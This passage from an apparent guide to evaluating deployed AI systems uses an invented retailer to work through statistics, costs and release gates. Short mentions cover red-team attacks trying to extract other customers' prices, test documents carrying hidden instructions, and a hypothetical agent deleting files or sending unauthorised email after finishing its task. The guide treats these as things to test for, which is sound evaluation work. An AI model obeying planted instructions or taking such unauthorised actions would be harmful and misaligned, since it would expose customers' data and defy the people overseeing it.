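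Many judges will not reach a kappa of 0.6. Soumik tried to improve agreement by having judges score separate criteria, explain their reasoning and repeat each comparison with the answers in reverse order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, but the best combination of model and method reached a kappa of only 0.549. The judges in that test had to decide which of two answers was better overall, which is a vaguer question than whether a document supports a statement. Ali and colleagues expect judges to pass 0.6 on unsupported and irrelevant statements, but not on whether an output covers the points an expert wanted. They have not yet tested this, and they recorded no agreement figures in their bank pilot.

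When kappa is too low, eVal rewrites the grading instructions and leaves the system under test unchanged. The disputed cases help guide the rewrite. For each one, Retolaza Ardanaz recommends recording both graders' reasons, the final decision and the cause of the dispute, such as an ambiguous scenario, different readings of the criteria, or a judge that accepted a fluent answer without evidence. If most disputes come from one ambiguous question, the retailer rewrites that question. The retailer leaves the disputed cases' grades out of the correction formula because these cases are not a random sample.

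Recalibration matters because the retailer rents both its assistant and its judge, and a new judge model may have different biases. Before switching judges, the retailer has the old and new ones grade the same stored explanations, so it can tell whether a jump in the failure rate comes from the assistant or the judge. A new version of the assistant also needs fresh human grades, even if the judge stays the same, because longer or more polished explanations can change how often the judge is wrong. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each version in a comparison and gives no corrected result with fewer than 15.

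## How many test runs are enough

Suppose the invoice-dispute assistant proposes the right amount in 97 of 100 test disputes. The same assistant might have got 94 or 99 right in another 100. The retailer's minimum is 96% and its target is 98%, so it needs enough runs to distinguish between the two. A few hundred can be enough for that, but ruling out a rare failure may take thousands.

### The sample size for a pass rate

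Score each run 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the true pass rate is p, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. In about 95% of tests, the two lie within 1.96 standard errors of each other. A team that wants a margin of error d therefore sets 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to d and solves for n:

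n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is a guess from a pilot or an earlier test. For a pass rate near 85% and a margin of five points, n is 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196. Ali and colleagues get this number for the bank's credit memos, where the minimum and target thresholds were five points apart.

A smaller margin takes many more runs because the formula divides by the square of d. At the same pass rate, a margin of one point takes about 4,900 runs. The retailer's thresholds are two points apart, and a margin of two points takes 280 runs at a pass rate of 97%.

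A test of that size can still fail a good system. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 98% and the gate requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 96%. With about 370 runs, the assistant would pass only half the time, because about half of all tests measure an accuracy below the true rate, which puts the lower end of the interval below 96%. The assistant needs about 630 runs for an 80% chance of passing.

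### Pass rates close to 100%

The usual 95% confidence interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the assistant passes all 50 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true pass rate is certain to be 100%. If it passes 49, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which is impossible for a pass rate.

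Ali and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for such rates. The usual interval takes its standard error from the measured rate. For a Wilson interval, the tester considers every possible true rate, works out the standard error that rate would produce, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measurement. With p̂ as the measured rate, the end points are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

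For 50 passes out of 50, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. For 49 out of 50, it runs from 89.5% to 99.6%.

### Outputs that share a document

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose graders check 200 statements, 20 in each of ten credit memos. If the model misread one company's accounts, many of the statements in that memo will be wrong for the same reason. For n outputs in total, with m per document and a correlation of ρ between outputs from the same document, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.3, the 200 statements provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones.

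Ali and colleagues therefore calculate intervals over documents. One way to do this is a bootstrap, in which software redraws whole documents at random many times and measures how much the pass rate varies. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. A team whose correct standard error was three times its estimate would need nine times as many runs to get the precision it thought it had.

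Repeated runs of one task are also not independent, because they share its difficulty. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its 10,140 runs. The standard error was 1.91 points, compared with 0.47 if the runs had been independent. Running every task just once would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the other 19 rounds made the average only slightly more precise. A company that wants a more precise pass rate should add new tasks before it repeats old ones.

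### Failures too rare to see

Suppose testers attack the invoice-dispute assistant 300 times and never obtain another customer's prices. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

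upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 runs.

Even 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence for a system that handles a million requests a month. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the system would fail 1,000 times a month. To show that it fails less than once a month on average, testers would need three million clean runs. At four minutes per run, 50 machines would take more than five months to complete them.

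The limit also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 attacks repeated 100 times each, they are good evidence only about those 30 attacks. For the most serious harms, a company needs a control that does not depend on the model, such as a database that never gives the assistant another customer's prices.

### Succeeding on every attempt

A pass rate does not show whether a system fails occasionally on every task or constantly on a few. Comparing it with pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts, helps to tell. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the measure in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and software checks the final state of the database. For a task with c successes in n runs, their estimate is:

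pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The simpler method of raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an assistant's true success rate on a dispute is 80%, its true pass^4 is 41%. Over many tests of five runs each, the formula averages 41% and the simpler method averages 52%.

Each of the n runs has to be a separate attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates the mistake of counting unit tests as attempts, using two hypothetical coding agents that each submit one program. One program passes four of its ten unit tests and the other passes two of five. With the tests counted as attempts, the formula for the chance of at least one success in five attempts gives 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second, although neither program works.

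In 2024, the best model in *τ-bench*, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded all eight times on fewer than 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded all eight times on just under 2% of them (0.612⁸). GPT-4o's failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and it solved some others nearly every time. The concentration was only partial, because if GPT-4o had either always passed or always failed each task, it would have succeeded all eight times on about 61% of them.

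Li and colleagues provide current figures on their own, different tasks:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Kimi K3's failures are spread over many more tasks. On the tasks each model failed at least once, Astra succeeded in about 21% of runs and Kimi K3 in about 48%. A company using Astra could look for the kinds of request the model usually gets wrong and send them to employees. With Kimi K3, it would be harder to decide which requests need a person.

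In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one. In one category of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly on all three attempts. Reading the logs of those attempts would help more than repeating them.

Repeating tests also raises the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running a $40,000 set of agent tests eight times would cost about $320,000. The retailer therefore runs 630 different disputes once and 100 of them four more times. With only 100 disputes, the margin of error on pass^4 can be as large as ten points, so the repeated runs can identify an erratic assistant but can't rank two similar ones.

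### Reliability across model releases

A model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months. Their reliability score combined consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the accuracy of a model's confidence in its own answers. The score rose moderately on the airline customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, a test of web research and work with files.

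Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy by scoring each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the runs all pass or all fail, and close to 0 if they split almost evenly. Small models often matched or beat large ones on this measure, partly because a model that fails every run of a task also scores 1. The score is therefore useful only alongside the pass rate.

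The evidence comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and other ways of combining the measures could show a different trend. The final paper corrects an error in how an earlier version calculated consistency, so consistency scores quoted from that version may be wrong. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat the consistency test whenever a vendor offers a more accurate model.

### Running one prompt 100 times

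Safety benchmarks usually contain many prompts and try each one only a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) instead used fewer prompts and ran each one many times. The method is borrowed from electronics, where engineers stress components to make hidden faults appear sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy, and tested them on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. All four models are now well behind the best.

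The shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. The deep test ran it 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. An AI judge labelled the responses, and anything other than a safe, coherent answer counted as a failure. Broadwater gives detailed results at temperature zero for two of the models:

| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score in the shallow test (maximum 1) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
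| Failure rate in the deep test | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Harmful responses in the deep test | 5.4% | 1.3% |

The models look almost equal in the shallow test, but Gemma failed 2.5 times as often in the deep one. Broadwater attributes the contrast to the extra repetition, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Averaging over three repeats instead of 100 makes a score noisier but does not systematically raise it. The shallow test also gives half credit when a model neither refuses a harmful request nor provides harmful content. Scored the same way, Gemma's deep results come to about 0.88, compared with 0.978 in the shallow test. That gap is too large to be chance, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

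The stronger finding is that, for every model, fewer prompts passed every run in the deep test than in the shallow one. A prompt that produces a bad response 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Shallow testing can measure the average well with enough prompts, but it misses many prompts that fail only occasionally.

Broadwater also projects about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That would be true only if all the queries resembled the test prompts, but few customers of an ordinary business ask for help with fraud. The judge also counted responses without an explicit refusal as failures, even if they contained nothing harmful, and these made up most of Gemma's failures.

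Temperature had no consistent effect on failure rates. In a preliminary trial on other prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8. Temperature zero is therefore not always the cautious choice, and a company should test at the setting its customers get.

Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 repeats per prompt. The retailer does 50 runs of each of its documents with hidden instructions, which gives it a 92% chance of catching an attack that works 5% of the time.

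### False alarms across many checks

A large set of tests can also stop a release when nothing is wrong. Suppose the retailer runs 20 checks on every new version of the assistant, and each raises an alarm if the new version does significantly worse than the old one. At the usual 5% level, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the checks are independent, they will stop a sound release 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The figure is lower if the checks tend to fail together. But if all 120 systems change once a month and have 20 checks each, the company can expect about 120 false alarms a month, and its engineers will soon learn to ignore them.

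The table compares three remedies. The third column assumes a real fault that one of the original checks would catch 80% of the time.

| Approach | Chance of stopping a sound release | Chance that the check catches the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 checks at the 5% level | 64% | 80% |
| Only five checks can stop a release | 23% | 80% if the fault affects one of the five |
| 20 checks at a corrected level of 0.25% | 5% | 37% |
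| 20 checks at 5%, with one repeat after an alarm | 5% | 64% |

Using fewer gating measures is the cheapest remedy. Ali and colleagues warn that more measures lead to more rejections, and their material-harm rule keeps the number of measures down. But the other 15 checks then no longer protect customers by automatically blocking a release.

The Bonferroni correction divides the original 5% level by 20, which gives a corrected level of 0.25%. Ali and colleagues use a refinement called Holm's method when they compare systems. It tests the strongest result at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19 and so on, which helps to identify several faults at once. It makes no difference when a single alarm is enough to block a release, because the strongest result still has to meet the 0.25% level. With either method, the team needs about twice as many runs per check to regain an 80% chance of catching the fault.

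A repeat test uses extra runs only after an alarm, and it misses fewer faults than the correction does. The team should use fresh cases and set the number of repeats in advance. If engineers can rerun a check until it passes, a fault that the check catches 80% of the time has a 67% chance of getting through within five tries.

Corrections make sense only for checks that look for a decline. If a gate requires proof that accuracy is above 96%, a stricter confidence level makes it even harder for a sound system to pass, and the remedy is more runs. A company also shouldn't correct its zero-limit tests, because if the assistant reveals another customer's prices during a test, that is a real failure however many other checks ran that day.

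The retailer can also save runs by stopping once the answer is clear, but it needs a stopping rule designed for repeated testing. If a team applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each 20% of the planned runs and stops at the first significant result, its false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. Broadwater suggests adding runs until the estimate stabilises, which limits the cost but does not give a known error rate.

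A sequential probability ratio test checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to stop. The software divides the probability of the results so far if the assistant gets 4% of amounts wrong, the most the retailer allows, by their probability if it gets 2% wrong, the target. Each wrong amount doubles this ratio, and each correct one lowers it by about 2%. The test stops when the results are 19 times as likely at one error rate as at the other. This keeps the chance of passing an assistant with a 4% error rate at about 5%, and likewise the chance of failing one with a 2% error rate. An assistant with no errors passes after 143 runs, and one with five errors in its first 30 runs fails by the 30th.

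On average, the test takes about 420 runs if the true error rate is 2% and about 330 if it is 4%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 760 for the same protection. If the true rate is between 2% and 4%, the test can take longer, so the retailer sets a maximum number of runs. It uses each dispute only once and puts the disputes in random order, because several early errors from one customer's contract could otherwise end the test too soon.

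## What testing costs and how to divide the budget

The invented retailer pays $206 for the 1,030 runs that measure its invoice-dispute assistant's accuracy, at 20 cents per run. Having two people each grade 100 of the assistant's explanations costs $1,333, at five minutes per explanation and $80 an hour. A company that budgets only for model fees can therefore leave out most of the cost of testing.

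The full cost of testing has five parts. The company pays for the models that run its systems during the tests and for the judge models that grade the outputs. Experts spend time writing cases, agreeing on correct answers and grading samples. The platform requires a licence, machines and engineers. Governance staff keep the inventory, negotiate thresholds and sign release decisions.

### Model fees

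Providers charge for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes, and one agent run can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 runs behind their HAL leaderboard, an average of $1.84 per run.

Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks HAL's costs down by test. Running one agent on GAIA's 165 tasks cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829. On simulated airline customer service, which is closer to the retailer's work, the median was 44 cents per task and the maximum was $3.61.

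Spending more did not reliably produce better results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares two agents on a test of website use. One completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, and the other 42% for $171. The agents used different models and different scaffolds, so the ninefold difference in cost could come from either.

Those were 2025 models. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what one pass through several tests cost in June 2026, with three newer models running in the same agent software:

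| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | $760 | $935 | $715 |
| GAIA (web research and files) | 165 | $122 | $297 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs involving images) | 517 | $1,453 | $641 | $2,270 |

Claude 5 was the cheapest of the three on one test and the most expensive on the other two, so a company can't work out its costs from a price list or from someone else's test. Running about 20 of its own tasks and scaling up the cost is safer.

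Some tests have become much cheaper. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, Princeton's pages list *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* at 42% for $510 and *Claude Opus 4.5* at 78% for $87. Opus 4.5's tokens cost a third as much as Opus 4.1's, and it ran in different agent software.

The strongest models are still expensive to test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall score, at average costs of $3.26 and $7.63 per task. Two weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, tied with each other at $0.25 and $1.40. By November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed $6.24 per task for Astra, with the same token prices but a different set of tests.

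These figures are for Astra's maximum effort setting, which lets the model reason longest. At the lowest setting, Artificial Analysis put the cost at $1.42 per task, but the score fell from 57 to 43. A company could cut its test bill by three quarters by testing at the lowest setting, but it would be testing a different configuration from the one its customers use.

### Judge fees

Lior Gavish, a co-founder of Monte Carlo, says grading with a judge model can cost more than running the agent, according to OODA Loop's *AI agent evaluations*. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about this cost.

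With some judges, grading can cost more than the attempt being graded. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, and a judge checks the results against 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one attempt by OpenAI's o1 at about $400 per paper. Grading that attempt cost $66 with the smaller o3-mini and would have cost about $830 with o1.

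A smaller judge saves money only if its ratings still match people's closely enough to be useful. The retailer can save money more safely by using fixed rules wherever they work, because checking a payment log this way costs almost nothing.

### Staff hours in hospital reviews

Measurements of staff time are rare, but *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* records the hours spent on audits of predictive models in three departments of Stanford's hospitals in 2021 and 2022. The models identified seriously ill patients with whom doctors should discuss wishes for future care. Auditors compared the models' predictions with clinicians' judgements, for all patients together and by age, sex and ethnicity.

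An audit took 115 person-hours on average, ranging from 88 to 145. At the retailer's rate of $80 an hour, the average audit cost $9,200. From start to finish, the audits took eight to ten months, partly because everyone involved had other work.

Grading was a small part of the work in the primary care audit. Clinicians spent nine hours giving and recording their judgements, while staff spent 51 hours getting them to do it and another 41 processing and analysing the data. The 51 hours included 26 on a scheme that rewarded clinicians with personally addressed bags of chocolates. A budget that only multiplies the number of outputs by the minutes needed to grade each one leaves out the rest of this work.

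The researchers attributed 40 of the 115 hours to revising code and presentations, which they would not have to redo, and estimated that they could repeat an audit in 75 hours. A company that automates the analysis and keeps the same graders could probably save more time.

These estimates come from one hospital system, and the models produced risk scores, which clinicians could check in a minute or two per patient. Checking an AI-written explanation against a contract takes longer. Still, the total is close to the 50 to 100 hours that many testers and deployers spent in Singapore's pilot, so about 100 hours is a reasonable first guess for a thorough assessment.

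The work continues after release. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes weekly reviews by staff from several disciplines at UW Health, a Wisconsin hospital system. It warns that counting this work as general IT overhead can hide whether employees have time for it.

Estimates from consultancies are harder to use. In Slater-Robins (2026), *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, David Menninger of the advisory firm ISG says that the biggest cost in many companies has been adding governance to AI systems after building them. This is plausible, since a team that never stored its system's logs will have to rebuild part of the system before anyone can audit it. But it is an analyst's impression, and a company can't budget from it. According to the article, tokens and licences are also likely to cost more than governance, but that will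 depend on how many people a company has reviewing outputs.

Stanford limits the hours it spends on testing by deciding which systems need its full assessment. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, a Dr. Shah says that transcribing a Zoom meeting, for example, does not need one. The retailer's risk tiers serve the same purpose.

### Why smaller tests can rank systems but misjudge failure rates

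Running fewer tasks is the most obvious way to save on model fees, and it works very well for static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions. Researchers cut the computing for HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept almost the same ranking of models. Others used 100 questions from MMLU, a 14,000-question exam, to estimate scores on the whole exam with an error of about 2%.

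Agent tests can be shortened much less, typically by a factor of 2 to 3.5. They have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga removed 44% to 70% of the tasks by keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, doesn't help rank them.

How much the number of tasks can be reduced depends on the test. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, needed 50 of 295 tasks to preserve the ranking on one test, an almost sixfold reduction. On a newer version of that test, it needed 52 of 63, which saves very little.

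A release gate depends on the absolute failure rate, which a shorter test may get badly wrong even if it ranks the assistants correctly. Suppose two assistants both pass 80 easy tasks, but on 20 harder ones the better assistant passes 14 and the other passes eight. Their failure rates are 6% and 12% on all 100 tasks, and 30% and 60% on the hard tasks alone. A short test made up of only the hard tasks would rank the assistants correctly, but its failure rates would be five times higher than those on the full test, so applying the retailer's thresholds to them would be a mistake.

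Ndzomga measured how well short tests predict full-test results for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The best short tests still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but they explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% in the easiest check. Ndzomga therefore advises against using short tests to make absolute claims about what an agent can do. The method also requires full-test results from at least five to ten agents, which few companies have for their own tasks.

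Keeping only cases with pass rates between 30% and 70% works particularly poorly for safety tests. If an assistant and its earlier versions pass 97% of cases, hardly any case will fall in that range. The filter would also remove cases that fail one time in 20, which are often the ones a safety team wants to find.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks. The table shows the median errors in an agent's estimated success rate for four of them on SWE-bench Verified, where a fifth is 100 tasks, and on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems.

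| How the tasks were chosen | SWE-bench Verified | USACO |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |
| In turn from groups of similar tasks | 1.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Tasks that about half of other agents passed | 12.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Tasks that an AI judge rated hardest on several factors | 25.8 points | 29.3 points |

Choosing tasks from groups gave the best estimates on five of the study's ten tests. For one agent, it cut the cost of testing from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. The method may have done poorly on USACO because it picks the longest tasks first and takes as many tasks from small groups as from large ones. Random sampling doesn't have these biases, and its margin of error is easy to calculate.

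Sampling at random within each group, in proportion to the group's size, combines the advantages of both. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that a partial test can save money while covering the wrong kinds of task, and sampling within groups makes this less likely. If the retailer instead shortened its dispute test by picking cases from the whole set at random, it could end up with no foreign-currency cases.

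Hard tasks are still useful for debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, 53% of the tasks that an AI judge picked as difficult revealed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen ones. So the retailer keeps two sets. Engineers use the hard cases to look for faults while they work, and the release gate uses only the representative sample.

All of these methods are still limited by sample size. The retailer can't shorten its gate test to 100 disputes, because even the 3.3-point error from random sampling is larger than the two-point gap between its thresholds.

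### Other ways to save

Running cheap tests first saves money whenever some versions fail them. Each version of a high-tier system needs 3,200 runs, which cost $3,200. If the harness starts with the 100 runs most likely to expose a fault, and three in ten versions fail a zero-limit check in those runs, the retailer saves $9,300 of the $32,000 it would cost to test ten versions in full. The gate remains as strict, because one such failure would have blocked the release anyway and a version that passes the early runs still has to complete the rest.

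Stopping individual runs early is riskier. Shi and colleagues trained a predictor on other agents' logs to end a run once its confidence in the outcome is high enough. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed agents' success rates by one or two points on average. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a software fault at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps checking its work. Those steps add little to a measure of ability. In a safety test, though, stopping early could miss an agent deleting a file or sending an unauthorised email at step 40, after it had finished the task correctly. The retailer therefore runs its safety tests to the end.

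Caching reduces the cost of sending the same text repeatedly. The provider stores its processing of, say, a long contract and charges less when the next request begins with the same words. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis reports a price of $10 per million input tokens, with 25% extra to store text and a 90% discount to reuse it. Sending the same 20,000 tokens of contracts and policies in each of eight runs would cost $1.60 without caching and 39 cents with it, a saving of 76%. The first run accounts for 25 cents of that and the other seven for 14 cents together. Caching does not change the price of output tokens.

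This kind of caching still produces a new answer on every run. Some harnesses also save complete answers and return them when a request is repeated. Reusing saved answers is fine for regenerating a report, but it would invalidate a consistency test, because eight copies of the same answer count as only one attempt.

A company can also reuse results that somebody else has paid for. The retailer can use a vendor's published scores to rule out unsuitable models without testing them, but it still has to test its own finished systems. If ten of its teams are considering the same model, they can share one general test of that model, and each team then tests only its own system.

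Testers can reuse a published result only if it includes more detail than a single score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that published results often omit the scaffold and the prompt, so other testers have to pay for the same runs again. The article promotes its own organisation's shared format, Every Eval Ever, which includes software to convert logs from several common harnesses. Its claim that reuse could save more than all the methods for shrinking tests is a guess, but a buyer can easily ask a vendor for case-by-case results in a standard format.

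### The invented retailer's budget

The retailer sets a standard number of runs for each risk tier. The prices per run include the judge's fee.

| Risk tier | Systems | Runs per system | Price per run | Cost per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 100 | $0.05 | $400 |
| Middle | 30 | 200 tasks × 4 = 800 | $0.20 | $4,800 |
| High | 10 | 400 tasks × 8 = 3,200 | $1.00 | $32,000 |
| Total | 120 | | | $37,200 |

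Twelve monthly cycles cost $446,400. The ten high-tier systems account for 86% of that and the 80 low-tier systems for about 1%. Cutting the low-tier tests would save almost nothing, but doubling the price of a high-tier run would add $384,000 a year. The retailer therefore checks the cost per run before it approves a new model for a high-tier system.

Cutting repeat runs would save the most money. If each high-tier system ran 100 of its 400 tasks eight times and the rest once, it would need 1,100 runs instead of 3,200, saving the retailer $252,000 a year. The average pass rate would be only slightly less precise, but the retailer would miss more intermittent faults. Eight runs have a 34% chance of exposing a fault that appears in 5% of runs, compared with 5% for a single run. The retailer keeps all eight runs per task for systems such as the one that ranks job applicants.

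A team can spend more than its tier's standard amount if its thresholds require it. The invoice-dispute assistant needs 630 different disputes, and its 1,030 runs cost only $46 more than the standard 800. Writing the extra 430 cases costs much more. At ten minutes each, they take 72 hours of expert time, or about $5,700, though the retailer can reuse them in later cycles.

Human grading would cost far more than all of this if the retailer did it for every system in every cycle. Having two people each grade 100 outputs from each of 120 systems, at five minutes per output, would take 2,000 hours a month, or $1.92 million a year at $80 an hour. For a low-tier system, grading would cost $1,333 per cycle, compared with $5 for the runs being graded.

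The retailer instead grades only the 40 middle- and high-tier systems, once a quarter. This costs about $213,000 and saves $1.7 million. The full annual budget is then:

| Item | How the retailer calculates it | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge use | 12 cycles at $37,200 | $446,400 |
| Human grading | 40 systems, four times a year | $213,300 |
| Independent assessments | 10 high-tier systems, 115 hours each | $92,000 |
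| Platform | Two engineers, 1,800 hours each | $288,000 |
| Governance | One employee, 1,800 hours | $144,000 |
| Total | | $1,183,700 |

The total uses Stanford's average time for an independent assessment and an assumed level of staffing. It excludes the harness licence and the work of writing the first set of tests. Writing those tests would cost $160,000 to $320,000 for the 40 higher-tier systems if each system took the 50 to 100 hours common in Singapore. Even without these two costs, model and judge fees make up only 38% of the total.

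### What quarterly grading gives up

Under this plan, nobody checks the judge's verdicts on the 80 low-tier systems. If the judge passes bad meeting summaries, the reported failure rate will stay too low for as long as the system is in use. The retailer accepts this because mistakes in that tier do little harm, but it may have put some systems in the wrong tier. Grading a different ten low-tier systems each quarter would cost about $53,000 a year and cover all 80 in two years.

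The 40 higher-tier systems also lose fresh human grades for most of their releases. If each system changes once a month, the retailer releases 480 versions a year, and people grade only 160 of them. The other 320 rely on a correction that was measured on an earlier version and may no longer fit.

The retailer therefore pays for an extra round of grading whenever a system or its judge moves to a new model, or a prompt edit noticeably changes the length or style of the outputs. One extra round for each of the 40 systems would add $53,000 a year. For smaller changes, the retailer uses the old correction but requires a wider margin above the threshold.

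Faults can also last longer when grading is less frequent. If the invoice-dispute assistant starts giving misleading explanations that the judge accepts, the problem could affect about 8,300 disputes before monthly grading catches it, or 25,000 before quarterly grading does. Wrong amounts are less of a concern because a fixed rule checks them in every test cycle.

Even with monthly grading, the corrected failure rate would have a margin of error of about ±3.6 points, assuming 100 human grades and a judge as accurate as the one in the earlier example. The retailer gets more for its money by adding the two extra rounds of grading, for about $107,000 in total, than by spending $1.7 million to grade everything every month.

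## Deciding whether to release, restrict or hold a system

eVal, the framework behind the invented retailer's risk tiers, turns test results into a decision with a rule short enough to run as a program. The rule has three possible outcomes: release the system, restrict it or hold it.

### eVal's gate, step by step

Managers agree on two thresholds before testing. The gate compares these with the unfavourable end of each measure's confidence interval, which is the upper end for an error rate and the lower end for accuracy. In Ali and colleagues' procedure, the software starts with the decision "release" and then checks each measure in turn.

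1. If the unfavourable end misses the minimum threshold, the decision becomes "hold", and no other result can change it back.
2. If it clears the minimum but misses the target, the decision becomes "restrict", unless it is already "hold".
3. If the interval contains both thresholds, the software flags the measure as needing more runs.

At the end, the software names the measure with the worst score relative to its thresholds, so the team knows what to fix first.

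Suppose the minimum standard for unsupported statements is 10% and the target is 5%. A system that fails 4% of the time can be released, restricted or held, depending on how many outputs the testers graded.

| Failures | Measured rate | Upper limit (Wilson) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 50 | 4% | 13.5% | Hold, and run more tests |
| 8 in 200 | 4% | 7.7% | Restrict |
| 80 in 2,000 | 4% | 4.95% | Release |

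A team therefore cannot get a system released through a lucky result on a small test. More runs help, but they get expensive when the measured rate is close to the threshold. With a 5% threshold, a measured rate of 4% needs about 1,830 graded outputs to pass, while a rate of 2% needs just over 200. Improving a borderline system is often cheaper than running enough tests to show that it meets the threshold.

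The rule does not work when the allowed failure rate is zero. The upper bound on a system's failure rate stays above zero no matter how many clean runs it completes, so eVal's gate would hold the system forever. The retailer allows no disclosures of another customer's data, so for that measure it counts failures instead. One disclosure holds the release, and a clean result counts only if the harness completed every planned attack.

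In the retailer's latest test, the invoice-dispute assistant refers 40 of 630 disputes to employees unnecessarily. It handles the other 590 itself and gets the amount right in 578, or 98.0%. No attack succeeds. The lower limit for avoiding unnecessary referrals is 91.5%, above the 90% target. The lower limit for correct amounts is 96.5%, above the 96% minimum but below the 98% target, so the gate restricts the release. The assistant would have needed 585 correct amounts to avoid the restriction.

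eVal's restrictions can be closer review, checks on a sample of outputs or a narrower scope, and they come with a dated commitment to reach the target. The retailer limits the assistant to disputes under $1,000 and has an employee check every proposed amount against the delivery record until 31 January 2027.

Adding a reviewer also creates an untested setup, so the retailer plants wrong amounts in the first week's proposals to see how many of them the employees catch.

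### The pilot at a global bank

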